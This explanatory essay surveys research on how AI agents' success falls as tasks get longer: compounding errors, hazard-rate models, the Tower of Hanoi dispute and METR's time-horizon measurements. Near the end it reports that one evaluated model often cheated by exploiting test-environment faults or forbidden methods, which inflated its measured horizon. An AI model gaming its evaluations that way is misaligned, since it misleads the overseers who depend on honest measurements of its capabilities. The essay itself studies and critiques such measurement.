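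Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant p. The growing length of the input or the model's own earlier mistakes might explain this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

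When the history contained no errors, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the long input itself reduced accuracy somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect under the same conditions. But when Sinha and colleagues put more errors into the history, accuracy at turn 100 dropped even in these large models. They call this effect self-conditioning and attribute it to pretraining, which teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, so that a history full of mistakes is likely to lead to another mistake.

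Increasing model size thus helped with long input but not with self-conditioning. Written reasoning removed self-conditioning in models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of only correct ones. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to complete the task correctly instead of producing a likely continuation. Or they may have worked on each turn afresh, because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the input and their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but deleting old turns from the input also helped Gemma 3 12B without thinking.

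Telling models to check their previous totals worked less well. Gemma models improved at first but then ran out of room for text, while the Qwen thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes during the check.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could carry out in a single turn with at least 80% success. In their September 2025 results, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate is constant, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540. The two models' accuracy on a single step would differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, yet GPT-5 could complete a task 18 times as long.

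A running sum is much simpler than an agent's usual work, so Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in annotated records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, for example because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. They acknowledge that deciding which steps in such runs are correct is a matter of judgement.

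### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A few months earlier, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) had drawn a much more pessimistic conclusion from failures on long problems. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could vary. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks requires at least 2^n − 1 moves. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well with a few disks, but their success rates collapsed at around eight disks, or 255 moves. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models do not develop problem-solving abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

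A constant error rate would produce a very similar collapse. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would solve the Tower of Hanoi 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.003% with ten. The drop looks sudden because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

Sinha and colleagues argue that the models had a correct plan for solving the puzzle, since they followed it for many moves before going wrong. An experiment by Shojaee and colleagues supports this reading: the models still failed at about the same puzzle size when the prompt included the solution algorithm. If they had lacked a plan, the algorithm should have helped. Shojaee and colleagues also treat failure to follow an algorithm as a limit on reasoning, so the dispute is partly about what to call reasoning.

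*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 wrote a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 15 disks. They were very accurate, although they would have had almost no chance of listing the 32,767 moves correctly one by one. Shojaee and colleagues reply that a test with tools does not show whether a model can work through the steps itself. That is a fair point about unaided execution, but an agent with a computer can avoid thousands of opportunities for error by writing a short program.

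The evidence is mostly against some critics' suspicion that the models ran out of space for their answers. With ten disks, the first error typically came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves, long before the limit. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position, and the model still had difficulty at about eight disks.

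Shojaee and colleagues also argue that random sampling of tokens did not cause the failures, because DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight disks even when they turned sampling off. This is not evidence against compounding, because the formula requires errors at some steps, and a model that always gives the same answer can still make them.

But a fixed error rate compounding over many steps doesn't explain some of the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12, so its error rate depended on the size of the puzzle. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, although they were well below their output limits.

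Failures on the River Crossing puzzle are the hardest to explain by compounding errors. Actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also present. With three pairs, the solution takes only 11 moves, which a model with 99% accuracy per move would complete about 90% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed, usually after about four valid moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web may contain few examples of the larger versions of the puzzle.

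Some of the original River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues point out that a boat for three cannot carry six or more pairs across under the rules, and Shojaee and colleagues later restricted their analysis to smaller puzzles. On solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably moved 100 pairs in a boat for four but often failed with four or five pairs in a boat for three. The puzzles it often failed were short and had few valid solutions, so length was not the obstacle.

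The Hanoi results are weak evidence that these models could not reason, because an execution error rate of about 1% per move explains most of the collapse. River Crossing is better evidence that at least some models from 2025 had trouble planning.

### From steps to half-lives

The same argument works for real tasks, which aren't divided into equal steps, if we measure their length by how long they take a human. The hazard rate is the chance of a fatal error in the next stretch of a task, given success so far. If this rate is constant, the probability of success falls exponentially with task length, just as p^t does.

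In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) applied this idea to METR's time-horizon data and found that a constant hazard fitted roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. If the hazard is constant, each agent has a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, but only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

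If the hazard is constant, the 50% horizon also determines the horizon at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 15 minutes and its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The 99% horizon should be about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700.

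People did not fit this pattern. In METR's data, their success rate fell to about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded on less than 1% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data mixed people of different ability.

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind about agents as well. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a reanalysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton, who used the Weibull distribution. For an agent with a 50% horizon of h, this gives

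success on a task of length t = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The hazard is constant when k = 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. At k = 0.6, the hazard falls by about a quarter whenever the elapsed time doubles. Newer models had a lower hazard overall, but k had barely changed.

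The value of k makes a large difference away from the 50% horizon, as the formula shows for an agent or person with a 50% horizon of one hour:

| | k = 1 (constant hazard) | k = 0.6 (typical agent) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| Success on a four-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A lower k means more success on long tasks and less on short ones. The absurd figure of 0.04 seconds shows how unreliable these curves are far from the data. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizon with any confidence, even though much useful work requires that level of reliability.

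### Why the curves cannot show a falling hazard

Hamilton's k describes a curve drawn through many different tasks. Differences in difficulty between those tasks can produce the same curve, so k does not necessarily describe what happens during one task.

Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on the harder half of tasks and four hours on the easier half. It will complete 45% of the one-hour tasks and 36% of the two-hour tasks. If we treated these figures as survival rates within a single task, an agent that survived the first hour would have a 79% chance of surviving the second, and the hazard would seem to have fallen steeply. The apparent fall comes from mixing the two kinds of task. The agent fails most of the hard tasks that take an hour or more, so nearly all its successes at those lengths are on easy ones.

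Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if tasks differ in difficulty and the hazard within each task follows a Weibull curve, the fitted k is only a lower limit on the k within tasks. A fitted value of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises during a task. More data of the same kind cannot show which is true, because all three produce exactly the same curve.

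Repeated runs of the same task help show how much tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks and the tasks are equally difficult, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it instead always completes half of the tasks and never completes the others, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. Zhao uses this agreement between runs to estimate k within tasks. On METR's data, the method gave no evidence of a falling hazard, and it suggested a rising hazard for the five strongest models in the older of two data sets.

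That estimate also depends on the assumption that the first ten minutes of a long task are as hard as a ten-minute task. Data that record only whether an agent finished usually cannot show whether this is true, so Zhao tested it directly.

### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao's tests used chains of simple arithmetic. The model received a starting number and two lists, a and b. At each step it multiplied the current number by the next entry in list a and added the next entry in list b. Each 24-step chain was identical to the first 24 steps of a 48-step chain, so any difference in the model's results on those steps had to come from the length of the task.

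In the pilot, Qwen3-8B worked on 100 chains at both lengths, eight times each, with written reasoning. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 (72%) when the task continued to step 48. In three further comparisons with new chains, the differences were 14, 13 and 10 percentage points. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b was 32 points less accurate on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps.

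These results are far from what p^t predicts. If accuracy per step had stayed the same, at least 76% of the pilot's long runs (0.87 squared) would have been correct to the end, but Zhao's figures imply that no more than 22% were. The errors were also concentrated at particular points in the task. In one of the later experiments, Qwen's failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

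Longer lists in the prompt contributed most to the drop in accuracy. In the experiment that separated the causes, lengthening the lists added only 144 tokens but lowered Qwen's accuracy on the first 24 steps by 11.5 points. Asking for more steps with the same lists had little effect on Qwen but a clear effect on gpt-oss-20b. When Zhao gave Qwen the correct result of step 24 and set the second half as a new task, Qwen's error rate returned to the level of a short task.

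Zhao tested two fairly small models on one kind of arithmetic, with no tools, so the size of the effect may be very different in real agents. The experiments still show that a model's accuracy on the same step can vary. This may also be why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle earlier with 12 disks than with 10.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) also reports a rising hazard, in nine older models on four artificial tasks. A constant accuracy per step best described the overall decline in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But in the longer runs, mean accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. One task was to follow a hidden chain of links, with one tool call per link. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with 8 links. At a constant accuracy per step, it would have succeeded in 76% of runs with 16 links, but it succeeded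 in only 13%.

Mittal found that shortening the model's history made the decline steeper, whereas Sinha and colleagues found that it helped. The tasks probably explain the difference. In a running sum, the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past, so old turns can only do harm. When later steps depend on details of earlier ones, shortening the history removes useful information along with the mistakes.

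### Longer tasks for working agents

On more realistic work, agents can do better than they would if errors simply compounded. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, with 23,392 runs in total. With a standard harness, the mean success rate was 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52.1% on longer tasks.

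Khanal and colleagues' averages do not support their claim that success falls faster than the geometric prediction, p^t. They treat a task of 30 minutes to 2 hours as roughly four short ones, which predicts a success rate of 0.763^4, or 34%, well below the observed 50.5%. Because the models differ so much, it is fairer to raise each model's own score to the fourth power before averaging. This gives 46%, still below the observed rate, and eight of the ten models beat their own predictions. To support their claim, they cite Qwen3 30B, one of the two exceptions, and Mistral Nemo, which did worse than predicted on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes but better on those of 30 minutes to 2 hours.

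The comparison depends heavily on how one measures length. Measured by the time they take people, the longest tasks are at least 24 times as long as the shortest. If the chance of failure per minute were constant, the success rate of GLM-4.5 Air, the best model on short tasks, would fall from 94.9% on those tasks to 28% or less on the longest, but it scored 66.7% on the longest.

Human time is a poor measure of how many steps an agent has to take. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. The models' scores, which include credit for partly finished work, fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks.

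The longest tasks also seem to be harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first part of the task in 1% of its runs on short tasks and 25% of its runs on very long ones. An agent still on the first part has had little time to accumulate errors, so greater difficulty at the start is a more natural explanation than Khanal and colleagues' interpretation that one error leads to another.

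### What recovery changes

An error has to be lasting to ruin a task. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on a fraction e of its steps and notices and repairs a fraction c of those mistakes. Its fatal error rate is then only e × (1 − c), and for a success rate of one half,

H ≈ 0.69 / (e × (1 − c)).

An agent that errs on 1% of its steps lasts about 69 steps if it repairs none of its mistakes, 690 if it repairs 90% and 6,900 if it repairs 99%. Repair can matter more than accuracy. An agent that errs on 5% of its steps but repairs 99% of those mistakes would last about 1,400 steps, twice as long as one that errs on only 0.1% of its steps but repairs none. If an agent could eventually find and undo every error, errors would lengthen the task but not make it fail, and p^t would no longer apply.

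A reliable check at intervals has a similar effect. At 99% accuracy per step and with no repair, an agent completes a 690-step task about once in 1,000 attempts. If the task is divided into ten parts of 69 steps, with a test after each part, and the agent returns to the last good result when a test fails, it needs two attempts per part on average. If it may try each part up to ten times, it completes the whole task 99% of the time, doing about twice the work of a single flawless run.

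Agents need a sign that an error has occurred before they can repair it. In the online shop, the failing refund test gave that sign, and without it the agent would have built on the fault. Mittal found that agents rarely recovered after their first error on tasks that gave them few signs that anything was wrong. Taking notes does not replace such signs. Khanal and colleagues gave agents a notepad that stayed in view throughout the task, and it did not clearly improve any of the ten models' results on tasks of more than 30 minutes.

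Voting can remove some errors even when no test exists. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. They used a separate model call for each move and gave it only the information needed for that move. For every move they sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of all others, and they threw out answers whose form suggested confusion, such as those in the wrong format. If each sample is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

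1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.9 and k = 3, the error rate falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 730, and the 50% task length rises from 7 steps to about 500. With p = 0.99 and k = 4, a million steps in a row would succeed 99% of the time, with about four samples per step. Meyerson and colleagues used relatively small models for this and did not need the strongest reasoning models.

Dividing the puzzle up was not enough. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, without voting, it failed at about eight disks. Voting alone is not enough either, because samples that share a misleading history will often make the same mistake. This may be why majority voting helped so little in Sinha and colleagues' running sums.

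Meyerson and colleagues also decided in advance what counted as a step, which is easy for a puzzle with known rules. A research project includes working out what the steps are. The most damaging mistake may be choosing the wrong hypothesis, and if most samples contain the same wrong one, voting will select it.

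## Measuring the length of task an agent can finish

### From human times to a horizon

Estimating a time horizon requires a set of tasks that both people and agents have attempted. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR first pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), each task typically gets about four attempts. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4). METR had no usable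 measurement for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate for those.

The agent then attempts each task six times, within a limit on tokens and time. That makes almost 1,400 runs, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t).

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and p/(1 − p) is the odds of success. α reflects how capable the agent is, and β reflects how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer. At a success rate of 50%, the logarithm of the odds is zero, so the 50% horizon is the value of t where log₂(t) = α/β. At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is the value of t where log₂(t) = (α − ln 4)/β.

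METR estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% chance of finishing a task about 12 hours long and an 80% chance of finishing one about 70 minutes long. These figures imply that β is about 0.41, so the odds of success fall by about a third each time the task doubles in length. On this curve, the model has a 60% chance of finishing a six-hour task and a 40% chance of finishing a 24-hour task.

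The logistic curve is a convenient choice. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems, and an exponential curve like Ord's ranked the models in nearly the same order as the logistic curve did.

### What the gap between 50% and 80% means

METR's estimates for four models from late 2025 and early 2026 show a large gap between the two success rates.

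| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (high effort) | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min | 55 min | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (high effort) | February 2026 | 6 h 30 min | 47 min | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10.3 |

The 50% figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from just under 3 hours to just over 12, according to METR. For Opus 4.6 it runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). These intervals account for how the estimates might change with a completely different set of tasks, so a comparison of two models on the same tasks is somewhat more reliable than the intervals suggest. The estimates in the first three rows may also be slightly too high, because METR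 first published estimates for those models before it corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026. The correction lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

The tasks Opus 4.6 can finish 80% of the time are only about a tenth as long as those it can finish 50% of the time. This ratio looks worse than the other models' ratios, but the difference may well be noise. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's method, which gives each model its own β, with a version that uses the same β for all models. On data held out from the fit, the shared β did better on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. With a shared β, every model has the same ratio between its 80% and 50% horizons.

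An agent with a 50% success rate can succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only with the tasks that had mixed results, so even with unlimited attempts and a perfect way of choosing among them, GPT-5 would have completed about two thirds of the tasks. The gap between 50% and 80% therefore reflects both erratic performance and kinds of task that the model cannot do at all.

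METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### Hours of difficulty, not hours of work

A 12-hour horizon does not mean 12 hours of running time, because agents often write a piece of code in one go and have less to look up than people do.

A 12-hour time horizon also does not mean that an agent can do any job that consists of 12-hour tasks, as METR itself explains. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. But the people METR timed did not know the projects, so their times resemble those of a new hire or a freelancer. A programmer who has worked on the same code for years might need much less time for an equivalent task, so the agent's horizon would be shorter if measured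 against that programmer. The tasks also come from a few technical fields, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people graded the whole result.

### How fast the horizon has grown

METR originally estimated in March 2025 that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The estimate most often quoted in 2026 is about four months. The two figures cover different periods and use different task suites, so the shorter doubling time does not by itself show that progress has sped up. METR's doubling times for both suites make it possible to separate the effect of the period from the effect of the tasks.

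| Period | First suite, 170 tasks | Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (using old estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Starting the trend line in 2023 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time from 196 to 165 days on the old task suite. Switching to the new suite shortens it further, to 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161. The switch made the line steeper because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new suite probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty. The suites are also far from independent, since Zhao counts 155 tasks in both.

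Still, the doubling time in both suites gets shorter as the starting date gets later, as it would if progress were accelerating. A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, and one of 131 days by 6.9. The faster trend has also been the better forecast. In January 2026 Cotra, allowing for some acceleration, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 had reached half of that, and by early March she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

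Doubling the time horizon need not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI systems and compared this with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose as the human time increased from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

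This might explain some of the fast growth since 2023, because GPT-4 started that period with a horizon of about four minutes. It does not explain the later growth, which happened above the range where progress was easy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had already reached an hour, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours about a year later, a doubling roughly every three and a half months. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is too uncertain to make that rate precise, but there was no obvious slowdown.

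The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would also be doubled, but the doubling time would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, since a person giving up after six hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

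An error would alter the trend only if it grew or shrank with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which the public data cannot rule out. Those people would finish sooner than a typical professional, so the hard tasks would look shorter than they are and recent models' horizons would be too low. The longest horizons could also be too high or too low because METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

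### Horizons in other domains

In 2025, METR compared horizons across nine benchmarks covering scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. METR (2026) reports that horizons grew at rates generally similar to the original seven-month doubling time. The lengths of the horizons differed between domains, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

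If horizons in two domains grow at the same rate but one is longer, the shorter one trails by a constant delay. Suppose the horizon is ten times as long in software as in robotics and both double every seven months. Robotics then reaches any given horizon about 23 months after software does. Robotics would still appear to fall further behind if the gap were measured in hours, because the gap grows from 9 hours when the software horizon is 10 hours to 90 hours when it is 100.

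The comparison gives some support to the idea that abilities rise together, since robotics and driving depend on grounding much more than mathematics does. That support is limited because different systems produced the results, so a driving system and a language model may have improved at similar rates for unrelated reasons. A horizon also depends on which people set the human times and which tasks the benchmark contains, as the Project Euler study notes about its own figures, so comparing horizons across fields is risky.

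### How computation and software affect the score

METR's agents work under a token limit, and the reviewers check whether each model had enough tokens. A limit that is too low will stop an agent halfway through a ten-hour task without affecting a ten-minute one, which lowers the 50% horizon and makes the curve steeper. A horizon therefore describes a model running under a particular token limit.

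The published evidence on how much computation contributes to longer horizons is indirect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an earlier estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in horizons, with a plausible range of 31% to 71%, and attributes the rest to growing computation. Horizons have grown by a factor of 6.9 a year since 2023, so a 46% share would mean that algorithms multiplied them by about 2.4 each year and computation by about 2.8. The estimate is based on successive models, so it does not show how much further one finished model would get with a larger token limit. To measure that, testers would have to run the same model on the same long tasks at several limits. More tokens would not help an agent that stops early, as Kirgis and colleagues' agents did when they left more than half of their money unspent.

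The harness also makes some difference. When METR moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran five models on the original tasks with both. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria, with horizons of 9.2 and 94 minutes, compared with 6.0 and 78 with Inspect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was longer with Inspect, at 164 minutes compared with 122, though the confidence intervals were wide. On the new suite, the three models that METR tested both ways had almost identical horizons. These differences are small compared with a trend that multiplies the horizon several times a year, but they can easily change the ranking of models released in the same month.

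### Why the suite reached its limit

The 50% point is easiest to locate when the suite contains plenty of tasks that the model fails. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and few of 16 hours or more. Near the middle of Opus 4.6's curve, doubling the length of a task lowers the success rate by about ten percentage points. An error of ten points in the measured success rate on long tasks, which is about three tasks out of 31, therefore changes the estimated horizon by a factor of about two. If a model solves nearly every task, the curve crosses 50% beyond the longest tasks, and the estimated horizon depends on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape where there are no data.

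In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not put an upper limit on its ability. But METR also found that Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise.

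METR (2026) then ran into a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it evaluated in June. The model often cheated, meaning that it exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. METR detected this more often than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
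|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

None of the three scores measures what the model could do if it kept to the rules. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate this, because a model that takes a forbidden shortcut might also have solved the task properly. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model did not do. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

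METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so even the standard score partly depends on that wording. It did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared.

### What METR uses now

METR's recent pre-release evaluations rely on a handful of harder tasks and on information from the developer. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access in September and used five tasks. One was a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Another tested conceptual reasoning with a collection of rated arguments. METR wanted to judge whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic,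 and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

METR examined Claude Mythos 5.2 in a similar way. In a summary published in November, METR (2026) calls the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR bases this judgement mainly on the speedrun and on what Anthropic disclosed in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. A speedrun is useful at this level because a better model can always find a faster method, whereas a pass-or-fail task cannot distinguish between models that all pass it. But a few tasks cannot represent software work in general, and outsiders cannot check a developer's private answers.

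On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) brought back the time horizon in a revised form when they published METR's results on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America reports that the update added much longer tasks and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is 3.6 months.

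The longer tasks make it even harder to measure how long humans take. Timing four people on each of a hundred 40-hour tasks would take 16,000 hours of skilled work, or about eight years for one person. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. The horizon therefore depends less on measured human performance than it originally did, and errors in expert estimates for week-long tasks would now affect the horizons of the latest models most.

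METR also added tasks that call for judgement, and it does not express the results of these in hours. In one task, models design new evaluations, and METR's staff rate the designs against a bar for usefulness. Faisal reports that Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier was "clearly below the bar". Even so, METR's staff did not consider any of the designs good enough to use.

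## What training on text and images teaches about the world

METR measures time horizons on tasks that consist almost entirely of code, logs and written instructions, and language models also learn mostly from text. The question of whether a system that learns only from text can connect its words to anything outside the text is older than language models.

### The argument that text is not enough

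In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the "symbol grounding problem". Someone who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, because every definition leads to more Chinese words and the learner never finds out what any of them refer to. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, concludes that people must learn at least some words in a way that doesn't rely on definitions. According to *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013), they probably learn these words from direct experience, through their senses and movement.

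In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models, retold in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023). In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns the statistical patterns in the messages so well that it can cut the cable and answer in place of either person. When the octopus sends the signal for "coconut", the recipient thinks of a coconut, but nothing seems to connect the signal to coconuts for the octopus.

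The argument has three premises:

1. Training teaches a language model only how tokens relate to other tokens.
2. Relations among tokens do not connect any of them to things in the world.
3. Words have a meaning of their own, independent of any reader, only if something connects them to things in the world.

If all three are true, a language model's words have only the meaning that readers give them.

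Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would be found out when someone asked it questions about objects it had never perceived, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version the two people may never notice the switch. With this change, the success of language models doesn't refute the thought experiment, but no conversation could settle whether the octopus's messages mean anything.

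### Replies to the argument

One reply denies premise 2. People write in response to the world, so the relations among their words reflect much of its structure. "I came, I saw, I conquered" lists three events in the order they happened, and words for things that occur together tend to occur together in text. A model is connected to those things through the people who wrote the text, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that indirect connections are normal. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they still refer to it when they use the words. The comparison is limited because people who learn about uranium from books already know many other things first-hand, while a model trained on text depends on people's reports for everything.

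Coelho Mollo and Millière require a history of selection in addition to an indirect connection to the world. Theories of biological function have the same requirement. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but pumping is its function because pumping explains why animals still have hearts. Similarly, they hold that a state inside a network represents something only if training preserved that state because it carried information about that thing.

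The two philosophers deny premise 1 in a later blog post, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They argue that developers no longer train models only to continue text, since they also reward accurate answers. Suppose a model often names Sydney as the capital of Australia because "Sydney" and "Australia" often appear together. If training rewards "Canberra" instead, the internal states that survive do so partly because Canberra is the capital.

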